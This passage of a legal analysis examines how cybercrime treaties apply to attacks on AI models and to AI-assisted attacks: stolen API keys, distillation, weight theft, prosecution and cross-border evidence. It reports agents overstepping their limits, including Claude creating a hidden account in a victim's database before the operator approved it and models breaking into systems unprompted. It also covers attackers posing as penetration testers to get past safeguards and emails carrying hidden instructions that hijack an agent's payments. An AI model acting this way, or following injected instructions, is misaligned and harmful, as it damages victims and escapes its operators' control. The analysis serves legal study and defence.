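Stolen credentials are the easiest case. An API key works like a password that lets a customer's software use a model. Anthropic found that the reseller networks often used keys and logins stolen from legitimate customers. Using another customer's key without permission from the customer or the provider is illegal access. It probably also satisfies any requirement that the offender breach a security measure, because it defeats the check that controls entry. Selling stolen keys is also misuse of devices if the seller intends the buyers to use them for illegal access, and states cannot opt out of that part of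 the offence.

Returning after a ban is also fairly strong evidence of access without right. Anthropic reports that when it banned nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company accessed Facebook without authorisation when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The court added that breaking a website's terms could not be enough by itself. This distinction is sensible because someone who breaks a clause in a long contract may never have read it, whereas someone who opens new accounts after a ban knows that the owner has refused them.

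A false name on a first account is less clear. The provider agreed to open the account, but legal systems differ, even for physical property, on whether agreement obtained by a lie counts as consent. Many services will open an account for anyone with an email address and a working card, so it's hard to call the name a barrier. The prosecutor has a stronger case if the provider checks identity documents, as Anthropic now does for some suspicious accounts, and the customer gets past that check with a forged one. Submitting the forged document might also be computer-related forgery, because the provider relies on it when entering into a contract.

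Regional blocks are the hardest to classify. Anthropic says it keeps Claude out of China for national security reasons, and it also refuses service to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company that routes its requests through Singapore defeats a technical control and knows that the provider doesn't want it as a customer. The defence would reply that a regional block checks where a request comes from, not whether the sender may see particular data. Few people would call it hacking when someone disguises their location in the same way to watch a foreign television service.

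National statutes could settle the matter differently. Section 202a of Germany's criminal code requires the offender to obtain data not intended for them by overcoming special security against unauthorised access. A defendant there could argue that the model's answers were intended for whoever held the account. In France, the highest criminal court in 2015 upheld the conviction of a blogger, Olivier Laurelli, who had found a government agency's internal documents through a Google search and downloaded them. The agency had left the documents exposed by mistake, so he had not bypassed any security. But he had noticed a login page and so knew that the agency meant to restrict access, and the court held that he had fraudulently remained in the system. A French prosecutor could use similar reasoning against a company that keeps using a service it knows it is barred from.

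Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also found ways around this control and recovered the full text. This is the best argument that a customer with a valid account committed illegal access, because the provider had used a technical measure to block access to specific information. The case resembles that of the chatbot customer who extracts other people's addresses. The defence would still argue that the model produced the text in an ordinary reply.

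### Is a copied model a "loss of property"?

Article 13 of the UN convention, which has "theft or fraud" in its title, requires the offender to cause another person "a loss of property", so it may not cover stealing a model.

Weights can count as property under the treaty's broad definition, but loss is harder to establish. An intruder who copies weights leaves the owner's copy in place, unlike a thief who transfers someone's cryptocurrency.

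A prosecutor could argue that the valuable asset was the secret, not the file. The argument works best if the intruder publishes the weights, since anyone can then use them and they are no longer secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about government disclosure of pesticide data, the US Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property and held that disclosing them to others ends the owner's property interest. The argument is weaker if the intruder keeps the copy private, because the Budapest commentary requires a direct loss and the developer has mainly lost future sales.

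National courts already disagree about whether copying can be theft. In *Oxford v. Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who had obtained an exam paper in advance, meaning to return it, had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information was not property under the Theft Act. The French court in Laurelli's case upheld a conviction for theft of the downloaded files, even though the agency still had them. So the French developer's own country might regard the copying as theft while another party to the same treaty does not, which could hinder extradition.

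Distillation fits Article 13 even less well. The competitor never takes the weights, and if it pays for every answer, it causes no obvious loss of property. Lying about its identity might satisfy the deception element of the offence, but the loss of property would still be missing.

Anthropic says that fraudulent networks pay with stolen cards and run up usage on other customers' keys. The cardholder or customer loses money, and the network gains a service that it would otherwise have to buy. The Budapest fraud offence covers this because the intended gain need only be an "economic benefit". The UN version requires a gain in "money or other property", so a defendant could argue that a model's answers are a service, not property. A prosecutor would point to the money that the network collects from its own users.

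### Copyright

Article 10 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention might also seem to cover copying, since it requires parties to punish copyright infringement committed wilfully, on a commercial scale and by means of a computer system. It leaves each party to define infringement under its own copyright law, in line with the international copyright treaties it has joined. A party may opt out in limited circumstances if it provides other effective remedies.

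A distillation campaign is on a commercial scale, but copyright protects the way an author expresses something. Training produces weights automatically, and no engineer chooses the individual numbers. The developer can claim copyright in the software that runs the model, so an intruder who takes that code along with the weights may infringe. A copyright claim in the weights alone is uncertain, and it is weak in countries that require a human author.

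Copyright protection for a model's answers is also doubtful, because most countries expect a human author, although a few protect computer-generated works. OpenAI's terms also transfer to users any rights the company has in the answers, so it has little copyright to enforce against someone who trains a model on them.

A distilled model is even further from infringing copyright. Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that when an attacker rebuilds a model from its answers, copyright protects the original's particular code, not what the code does. Even if the original and the copy are the same type of model, their implementations will probably differ. A successfully distilled model may answer like the original while having entirely different weights.

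The UN convention has no copyright offence, as Digital Watch notes, and Article 4 does not add one. That article requires states to ensure that offences under other UN conventions are also crimes when committed through computer systems, but it expressly creates no new offences. The main rule requiring states to punish commercial copyright piracy is in the TRIPS Agreement, which is a World Trade Organization treaty, not a UN convention.

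### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law often covers conduct that the cybercrime offences do not, as it did in Ding's prosecution. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Weights on a restricted server fit that description well, and an employee with a valid password can still be liable for taking them. Weights that a developer publishes for download do not qualify because they are no longer secret.

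Whether distillation breaks trade secret law depends partly on how the copier got the answers. The US statute treats reverse engineering as lawful but lists "misrepresentation" among the improper ways to acquire a secret. A customer who studies a model openly therefore has a good defence, but one who uses thousands of fake identities may lose it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could have asked for a single quote. An AI developer could make the same argument about millions of answers. But the developer would have to identify the secret, and a skill that the model displays to every customer is hard to describe as one.

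Neither cybercrime treaty requires states to criminalise trade secret theft. TRIPS requires states to protect confidential business information, but not through criminal penalties, and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets harmonises only civil remedies. Some states, including the United States and Germany, make trade secret theft a crime, but English law has no general offence covering it.

Contract law remains an option, but Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that terms of service bind only the customer who accepted them. If that customer publishes the copied model, the developer has no contract with the people who download it.

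### Crime or competition?

The opposing view is that distillation is ordinary competition, and much of the evidence supports it. AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal. Chinese researchers have described it openly. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University explained how it turned about 5,000 selected answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. Companies in other industries routinely buy a competitor's product and study it to make a cheaper one. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls.

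Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method. It objects to fraudulent access and to the loss of safeguards when someone copies a model. Those objections support a charge over the stolen keys and cards, but they do not make training on another model's answers a cybercrime. An AI company that copies a model openly through its own account should face little legal risk under either treaty.

Governments have so far responded mainly through politics and trade law. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced in the US House on 15 April 2026. The bill would create a public list of companies that extract American models and, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), would allow but not require the president to freeze their assets. A House committee approved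 it on 22 April. The next day the White House promised to share intelligence with AI companies and consider ways to hold foreign actors accountable, and the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

In July, American officials warned Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu that some of the conduct could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but promised nothing specific. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any company on its export blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

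Sanctions suit the American government because it can impose them using secret evidence, without proving a crime or getting China's cooperation. They don't help a developer in a country with less economic power, because that country would still need an offence that both states recognise.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also recommends that AI companies defend themselves by subtly altering their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less. A company that goes further and makes its answers harmful to train on is doing roughly what artists do with Nightshade. It has a similar defence, since it changes only its own output and its terms forbid the training. But the company is selling those answers, so if its suspicion is wrong, an honest customer has paid for advice that it deliberately made worse.

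## Naming the offender and establishing jurisdiction

Anthropic matched some of the distillation traffic to the public profiles of particular employees, but a prosecutor who charged those people would still have to prove that they sent it. Attribution in a criminal case involves separate findings about which machine or account took part in the attack, which person is criminally responsible, and whether a state backed that person. News reports tend to treat all three as a single task, but good evidence for one can be almost useless for another.

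### Account, person and state

Investigators link an attack to an account or machine through login records, internet addresses, payments and similar traces. Police can act on these traces without much certainty. An American judge can issue a search warrant on probable cause, many other legal systems require reasonable suspicion, and a request to preserve data under Article 29 of the Council of Europe convention needs only a brief summary of the facts. The standard is higher at trial. If the whole case depends on the account, the prosecutor must prove the attack's link to it as firmly as everything else.

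An account does not show who was using it, and AI agents make the user even harder to identify. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe Moltbook, a social network for agents that launched in January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of nearly ninety each. A badly configured database then exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. If one of those agents had carried out an attack, its owner could plausibly have said that a stranger was controlling it.

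A common-law court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, while in France the judges or jurors must be inwardly convinced of guilt. The prosecutor has to exclude any realistic possibility that the culprit was a colleague or someone who had stolen the password. A seized laptop, messages to an accomplice or a payment from the suspect's own bank card usually helps more than another IP address.

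None of the seven treaty offences requires proof that a state was involved, so a prosecutor usually doesn't need to address that issue. National law has exceptions, such as the American offence of economic espionage in Ding's case, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents.

State involvement matters mainly when one government holds another responsible under international law. A state answers for its own officials and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the Contra rebels did not alone make the United States responsible for their abuses. To be responsible, it would have needed "effective control" of the operations. International courts have no single standard of proof, but in the Bosnian genocide case (2007) the same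 court demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. A government that only makes a public accusation doesn't have to satisfy any court, and in 2018 the British attorney general said that international law does not oblige a government to publish the evidence for its accusation.

A public attribution by a company or an intelligence agency is a conclusion, not proof of guilt. A criminal court needs the evidence behind it and witnesses whom the defence can question. Agencies often refuse to supply either because that would expose their sources. When analysts express "high confidence", they usually mean they are confident that a group or government was responsible, which is weak evidence that a particular defendant carried out the attack. An attribution is still a good lead, and an engineer from the company that made it could testify about what its logs contained.

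### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

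Anthropic was well placed to identify the accounts because the attackers were using its own service. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. But it named no person in its report and gave no grounds for stating that the group was Chinese or worked for a state. The technical details in the report are better evidence of automation than of nationality. The attackers sent thousands of requests, several per second at the peak, and relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. Investigators can sometimes link attacks through custom malware that only one group uses, but anyone can download these tools.

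Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, for other defenders to compare with their own records. Some also doubted that the AI had done as much by itself as Anthropic said. There can be good reasons to withhold such details, including victims' confidentiality and a continuing police investigation, but the complaint is still fair with regard to the attribution, which outsiders cannot check. Csernatoni and Pawlak later repeated the attribution, writing that "China-linked groups" had carried out the campaign, but this adds no evidence for it.

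Anthropic notified the authorities and affected organisations and improved its detection systems. In December 2025 its researcher Logan Graham testified about the campaign to a US House committee. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone publicly. The research library Malpedia, in its entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), also lists 37 numbered groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Analysts can use these numbers to follow a pattern of activity over time, but an extradition request has to identify a person.

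### Intent when the agent chooses the steps

Both treaties provide only for the liability of people and legal persons, such as companies. A prosecutor therefore has to find the human decisions behind an attack, even if Csernatoni and Pawlak are right that AI systems can increasingly function as "actors themselves".

The espionage campaign involved many human decisions, even though Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. That approval matters more legally than Claude's hours of work, because someone who chooses a target and approves a break-in intends the access, even without knowing which flaw the software will use. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate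 cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. A prosecutor could use that lie to show that they knew they had no permission, since a real tester could name a client.

Claude took some steps before anyone had specifically approved them. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created a hidden user account before the operator reviewed the results. Adding the account changed the victim's data and gave the attackers a way to return. The defence could argue that the operator had approved only copying, and the prosecutor would reply that anyone who sends an attack tool into a database accepts that it may create a way back in. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work. Trying one of them would be at most attempted illegal access, which the Budapest Convention does not require states to punish.

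Intent is much harder to prove when the operator gave the AI agent a lawful task. Suppose a market-research firm tells its agent to collect a competitor's prices. The agent finds a leaked password, logs in to the competitor's server and copies an unpublished price list. Whether the operator is criminally liable depends on what they knew.

| The operator's position | Mental state | Illegal access |
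|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to use any password it found | Direct intent | Met |
| Had seen the agent do this in tests and ran it again, accepting that it might do the same | Acceptance of a known risk | Depends on how national law defines intention |
| Never thought about it, although a careful operator would have | Negligence | Not met |
| Could not reasonably have foreseen it | No fault | Not met |
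| Found out while the agent was still copying files and let it continue | Intent from that moment | Arguable, because the agent had already entered; stronger if it logs in again |

German courts generally treat accepting a known risk as a form of intention. English law on unauthorised access is narrower, because a person must intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised. England's offence of impairing a computer also covers recklessness about the damage, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. An operator who had seen their AI agent misbehave in tests could therefore be guilty in Germany but probably not in England.

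The best evidence that a firm accepted the risk of a crime would be its own test results, or an engineer's warning that someone ignored. General knowledge is weaker evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without instructions, any operator could have known that agents sometimes break into systems, but knowing this is different from accepting that it will happen this time. Otherwise, everyone who used an agent after reading the news would be accepting the risk of a crime.

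A state may also choose to punish negligence. The Council of Europe's working group on AI listed criminal intent, liability and negligence among its research questions in 2025. The objection is that a negligence offence would expose ordinary users to prosecution for the behaviour of products they cannot inspect. A narrower offence for operators who ignore a specific warning would avoid most of that problem.

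### When the operator is a company

Under Article 12 of the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable if a person in a leading position, such as a director, commits the offence for the company's benefit. It can also be liable if such a person fails to supervise someone under the company's authority who then commits the offence for the company's benefit. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative.

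Poor supervision is therefore enough to make the company liable, even though negligence is not enough for an individual. But the article requires that "a natural person" commit the underlying offence. The Council of Europe's commentary refers to a company's "employees or agents", meaning human representatives, not software. The company can be liable if a director carelessly lets an employee break into a competitor's server, but the treaty does not require any liability if the director carelessly lets an AI agent do the same and no human intended it. This gap will grow as companies give AI agents work that employees used to do.

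Article 18 of the UN convention, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, is shorter and requires states to make companies liable for "participation" in the offences, consistent with their own legal principles. It doesn't mention a leading person or a benefit to the company, so legislatures have more freedom in designing the rule. Liability still depends on an offence, and the offences require intention.

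Neither treaty makes an AI developer liable merely because a customer misuses its model. Both require an accomplice to act intentionally. Under the Budapest commentary, service providers need not monitor content to avoid liability, and companies are not liable for crimes that customers commit on their systems. Anthropic would therefore not be an accomplice to the espionage campaign even if its safeguards had been poor.

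### Four states with a claim

A prosecutor who has identified a suspect needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the offence. Suppose the Portuguese bank now buys its fraud detector from a developer in France, which keeps the training data on servers in Japan. A Brazilian citizen in São Paulo breaks into the servers and relabels the data so that the model approves their own fraudulent payments. The bank loses money. All four states are parties to the Budapest Convention.

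| State | Connection | Basis for jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The attacker acted there and is a citizen | Territory and nationality |
| Japan | The servers and the altered data are there | Territory |
| Portugal | The bank lost money there | Territory for the fraud; for the other offences, the victim's nationality if Portuguese law allows it |
| France | The developer whose data the attacker altered is there | The victim's nationality, or a wider national rule on territory |

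Both treaties require a state to have jurisdiction over offences committed in its territory, and the Budapest Convention allows no reservation on this point. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, a state has jurisdiction over an attack on a computer system in its territory even if the attacker is elsewhere, so Japan's claim is secure. Brazil's is too, because legal systems generally treat a crime as committed where the offender acted.

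Portugal's jurisdiction depends on the charge. Loss of property is an element of fraud, so part of that offence took place in Portugal. But the illegal access and the data interference were complete in Japan before the bank lost anything, and the loss was only a consequence of them. French law treats an offence committed through an electronic network against a company headquartered in France as committed in France. The Budapest Convention permits this rule because it does not exclude jurisdiction that a state claims under its own law.

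The treaties differ on nationality. If the attacker had acted from Norway, the Budapest Convention would require Brazil to have jurisdiction over its citizen, provided that the act was also a crime in Norway and Brazil had not made a reservation. Article 22 of the UN convention makes jurisdiction over nationals optional. It also expressly lets a state claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of its nationals or when the offence is against the state itself, which would apply to the government agencies in the 2025 campaign.

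A country whose cables only carried the attacker's traffic has a weak claim to jurisdiction. The Budapest drafters decided against a similar claim for states that register satellites, partly because a satellite often just relays communications. The answer is less clear for AI services, because an agent's servers do much more than relay a message. The United States, where the servers were, would therefore have a reasonable claim over the hijacking of the Canadian wholesaler's agent, even though the sender and the victim were both elsewhere.

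Neither treaty ranks competing claims to jurisdiction. States should consult where appropriate, and the commentary accepts either a single trial or separate trials for different defendants. Under Article 39 of the UN convention, states should also consider transferring proceedings so that one country can handle the whole case. In practice, the state that holds the suspect has a great advantage. Jurisdiction gives Portugal the right to try the attacker but not to send police to São Paulo. Article 5 of the UN convention expressly bars states from using such powers on another state's territory.

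### Extradition, or prosecution at home

If Portugal asks Brazil to extradite the attacker, Brazil will refuse, because its constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens. Many other states have similar rules. If Portugal then asks Brazil to prosecute, Article 24(6) of the Budapest Convention requires Brazil to submit the case to its own prosecutors, treat it like any comparable offence and report the outcome.

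Brazil must seriously consider prosecution, but it does not have to bring charges. Portugal has to request extradition first, even though it knows Brazil will refuse, because Brazil has no obligation without a request, according to the Council of Europe's commentary. Portugal must then ask Brazil to take over the case and send its evidence. The bank's engineers might also need to explain to a Brazilian court how the altered labels changed the model.

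The duty to prosecute applies only to some refusals to extradite. Article 24(6) of the Budapest Convention applies when a state refuses because the suspect is its national or because it considers that it has jurisdiction itself. Article 37(11) of the UN convention applies only to refusals based solely on nationality and, unlike Article 24(6), does not require the state to report the outcome. The UN convention also accepts some states' practice of surrendering a citizen for trial on condition that the person returns to serve any sentence. In 2018, the High Court in London refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government systems, partly because of the danger to his health. A refusal for that reason alone creates no duty to prosecute under either treaty.

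If a country has not criminalized an attack, it cannot prosecute the attacker, and the dual criminality requirement can also block extradition. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread from the Philippines to millions of computers worldwide. Investigators identified a student, Onel de Guzman, but prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against releasing a virus. For the same reason, the United States could not have him extradited. The Philippine legislature passed such a law within weeks, but it did not cover what he had already done.

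Far fewer countries lack cybercrime offences today, but some still do. Cybil Portal's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2025) summarises a Council of Europe review that found 68% of countries had substantive cybercrime offences by 2024. AI attacks could recreate the problem even among countries with such offences, for instance if American law covers a poisoned website but the law of the suspect's country does not. That country would have no duty to prosecute either, because Article 24 covers only offences that both states punish.

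The American prosecutor would have three options. The same facts might support another charge, such as fraud if the attacker profited. The suspect's country might extradite without dual criminality. Or the prosecutor could wait for the suspect to travel, and extradition would then depend on the law of the country that makes the arrest.

### Why states rarely hand over their own hackers

Even if investigators identified the people behind the 2025 campaign and proved that they were Chinese intelligence officers, the victims' governments would be unlikely to gain custody of them. China and the United States have no extradition treaty, and neither cybercrime treaty binds China yet. China also forbids the extradition of its own citizens by law, as Russia does in its constitution.

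Ratifying the UN convention would change little. China would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors, who would decide whether to charge officers for following their government's orders. The prosecutors could reply that the officers acted with right. The commentary to the Budapest Convention says that the offences do not affect conduct under lawful government authority, including acts to protect national security. That passage presumably concerns a state acting under its own law at home, and a French court would hardly accept Chinese authorisation as permission to enter a server in France. But many governments authorise their own intelligence services to hack abroad, so the conduct may not be a crime in the state that ordered it, in which case the dual criminality requirement would not be met.

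Both treaties also let states refuse requests on political grounds. Article 37(15) of the UN convention lets a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their nationality or political opinions. Article 27(4) of the Council of Europe convention, which applies where two states have no other assistance treaty, lets a state withhold evidence if it considers the offence political or believes that helping would prejudice its sovereignty or security. A government that sponsored an attack could easily make that argument. An officer on trial abroad might also claim immunity for official acts, although states disagree about whether immunity covers secret operations in other countries.

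Under *Nicaragua* and the rules on state responsibility, a victim state can also demand that the responsible state stop and pay compensation. But it would need a court with jurisdiction over both governments, and powerful states seldom agree to that. *Cybersecurity and the fight against cybercrime* (2025) argues that criminal justice is no longer the preferred response to cyber threats in general. For state-backed attacks, governments often turn to sanctions, public accusations and technical disruption, which do not require bringing a defendant to court.

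Prosecutors sometimes catch people who work for a foreign state, usually because they live in or travel to a country that will extradite them. In 2017 the United States charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers over the theft of data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada. He gave up his right to fight extradition and received a five-year sentence in 2018, while the FSB officers stayed in Russia, out of reach. Also in 2018, Belgium arrested Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had travelled there to meet a source, and extradited him to the United States. A US court later sentenced him to 20 years for conspiring to steal aviation secrets.

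An indictment can affect a suspect even when their government protects them, because foreign travel is risky for as long as the charges stand. This may matter most to contractors, who have less protection than officers and may want to work or study abroad. But prosecutors need a name to indict, and the account records that could identify the suspect are often on servers in a third country.

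## Obtaining evidence held in another country

Suppose the attacker in Brazil used a chatbot to write the script that relabelled the Portuguese bank's training records. The American company that runs the chatbot may hold the whole conversation, but Portuguese police have no power to search its servers, and the company will routinely delete the conversation unless someone stops it. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, a web page on its newest cybercrime treaty, only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision. The page attributes this to the territorial limits on police powers, since the evidence may be in foreign, multiple or unknown jurisdictions.

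### What proves an attack on a model

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records, such as names, payments and login addresses | AI provider, cloud company, payment firm | Usually the life of the account and some time afterwards | Which account took part |
| Prompts and outputs | AI provider, sometimes the customer | Often 30 days | What someone asked the model to do |
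| Agent action logs | The business that runs the agent, and the services the agent used | As long as each business chooses | Which emails the agent read and what it then did |
| Dataset versions | Developer or public repository | As long as someone keeps old copies | What changed, and when |
| Fingerprints of weight files | Developer or public repository | As long as someone keeps the record | Whether two files are identical |

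Prompts and outputs disappear fastest. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic normally deleted requests made through their programming interfaces within 30 days, and erased conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them, according to their policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing. Anthropic kept conversations it had flagged for breaking its rules for up to two years, so a provider that notices an attack may have good evidence of it for much longer than one that doesn't. Companies change these periods, so an investigator should check the current one on the first day.

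A court can override a company's policy of deleting logs. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

The law sets few minimum retention periods for agent logs. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems, but its high-risk list doesn't include fraud detection in financial services, so the rule wouldn't help the Portuguese bank.

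The victim's own records are the easiest to obtain. Under Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, police may access data in another party's territory if it is public, or if a person with lawful authority to disclose it consents. The bank can therefore let Portuguese police copy its training records from the rented servers in Japan without asking the Japanese government. Police can also copy a poisoned web page that anyone can read. They can't use Article 32 to access the attacker's account, because the attacker won't consent. The UN convention has no equivalent of Article 32.

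### Random outputs, updated models and chain of custody

An investigator who wants to show that the Norwegian email caused the Canadian wholesaler's agent to pay might give the agent the same email again. The test may fail even if the accusation is true, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so it can follow a hidden instruction once and not follow it the next time. If the instruction works with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it works at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, twenty tries have a 64% chance of reproducing the attack and about ninety have a 99% chance, so a handful of failed replays is weak evidence for the defence.

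A successful replay shows that the email can make the agent pay, but not that it caused the original payment. The original log is better evidence. It should show the agent opening the email and then sending the order to the bank, ideally with matching entries in the mail server's and the bank's own records. The agent's written explanation of why it paid is poor evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account that does not match what happened inside it.

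Providers also update their models, sometimes without changing the name customers see. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but the same weights can behave differently with new standing instructions, filters or tools. A preservation request should therefore ask for the conversation and for the exact model version, settings and instructions in use at the time.

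The prosecutor must then show that nobody altered the evidence between its collection and the trial. The chain of custody is the record of everyone who held it. For files, investigators rely on a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the whole file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit changes the string. If police find a file in Australia with the same fingerprint as the French developer's weights, it is almost certainly an exact copy.

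A thief can defeat that test by changing one weight or compressing the file. An expert would then have to compare the weights themselves, since a lightly altered copy is much closer to the original than a separately trained model. Neither method works for distillation, because the copied model has its own weights. The prosecutor would instead need the questions and answers, which the French developer holds, and the competitor's training records, which are in Australia.

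### Is an AI company a "service provider"?

Several of the faster procedures apply only to a "service provider". The Budapest Convention defines this as an entity that gives users the ability to communicate by means of a computer system, or any other entity that processes or stores data on behalf of such a communication service or its users. *Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2024), a guide from Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, sets out this definition. Article 2 of the UN convention contains an almost identical one.

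A chatbot company could argue that it falls outside the first part of the Budapest Convention's definition of a service provider, because its customers talk to a machine and the treaty's commentary describes that part as covering services that let users communicate with one another. The second part, which covers companies that process or store data for users of a communication service, fits much better. The chatbot's customers use an internet connection, and the company processes and stores their prompts for them. The commentary gives hosting companies as an example, and a company that runs a model on its servers for customers does similar work. The commentary excludes a mere provider of content, such as someone who rents space for a website, unless that person also offers a data-processing service.

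Most hosted AI services are therefore service providers, and so is a repository where developers share models. The Canadian wholesaler is not one, because it runs the agent for itself. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop has no AI provider, so police would have to seize the laptop.

An AI company doesn't have to be a "service provider" to receive a domestic production order, because Article 18(1)(a) of the Budapest Convention and Article 27(a) of the UN convention cover any "person". A reluctant company can use the definition of "service provider" to resist the shortcuts described below, but not an ordinary order from a court in its own country.

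### Preserving the data

An investigator should first stop the deletion. Article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to run a 24/7 contact point. Under Article 29, the Portuguese contact point can ask its American counterpart to have the chatbot company preserve the conversation, and Portugal must say it will follow up with a formal request for the data.

Preservation freezes data without disclosing it to the foreign police, so states readily accept it. The requested state must keep the data for at least 60 days. Once the formal request arrives, the state must keep preserving the data until it decides whether to grant the request.

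Article 42 of the UN convention copies this procedure, including the 60-day minimum. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 25 caps a domestic preservation order at 90 days but lets a state allow renewals. A slow request can outlast the first order, so police should keep track of the renewal date.

Attackers often route their traffic through several countries. If the American authorities find that a provider in a third country carried it, Article 30 of the Budapest Convention and Article 43 of the UN convention require them to give Portugal enough traffic data to identify that provider and the path. Portugal can then send another preservation request before the data is deleted. This would help against the resellers in the distillation campaigns if each country in the chain is a party.

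The network depends on national powers that many states lack. According to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, only 54% of states had specific procedural powers for electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025. Many others rely on general rules for search and seizure, so a contact point available at any hour may still need a search warrant to preserve a log file.

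Preservation cannot recover data that a company has already deleted. Neither treaty requires AI providers to keep all users' prompts in case they become evidence, and such a rule would create an enormous store of private conversations.

### Mutual legal assistance

Portugal normally needs mutual legal assistance to read the preserved conversation. Under this formal procedure, one state obtains evidence for another. The Portuguese prosecutor drafts a request and has it translated, and Portugal's central authority sends it to the US Justice Department. American prosecutors then apply for a warrant, because American law generally requires probable cause for the content of private messages. The company gives the data to the American authorities, who send it to Portugal.

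Each stage takes time, and officials often return requests that lack a fact their own law requires. In 2014 the Convention Committee found that a response usually took between six and 24 months. The European Commission has put the average at ten months. Requests about AI models may well take longer at first, because officials have to understand why, for example, a conversation with a chatbot is evidence of an attack on a bank.

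Eurojust explains that Articles 25, 27 and 28 of the Budapest Convention, which cover requests for assistance, serve states that have no other assistance treaty with each other. Under Article 40(7) of the UN convention, an existing treaty likewise takes priority unless both states choose otherwise. The UN convention requires a state to act "as soon as possible" and to take account of suggested deadlines, but sets no number of days. Its Article 44 requires a faster response when the data is particularly vulnerable to loss or modification, as chatbot logs are.

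Article 40(19) of the UN convention would also bar Portugal from using the evidence in a different investigation without the consent of the country that supplied it, though Portugal could still disclose material that helps the defence. If the conversation revealed an unrelated theft of another company's weights, the prosecutor would need consent to use it in that case. Article 40(18) allows witnesses to testify by video, so an engineer at the AI company could explain the logs without flying to Lisbon.

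### Direct orders under the Second Protocol

States designed the Second Protocol to avoid much of this delay. The Convention Committee approved the plan for negotiations in June 2017, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2022). The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and is still not in force four and a half years later.

The protocol needs five ratifications and has four, from Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica, according to the Council of Europe (2026) and its status page, which listed events up to early October. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027. Even then it would bind only the states that had ratified it. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Brazil and Australia are not among the 52 signatories, so the protocol wouldn't help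 Portugal obtain the attacker's records in Brazil or France obtain the competitor's records in Australia.

The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) contains four procedures for getting data from companies faster. Article 6 lets police in one state ask a domain-name registrar in another who registered a domain. Investigators would naturally start with this request if someone bought an expired domain to poison an image dataset. The registrar's state must allow the registrar to answer but doesn't have to compel it to.

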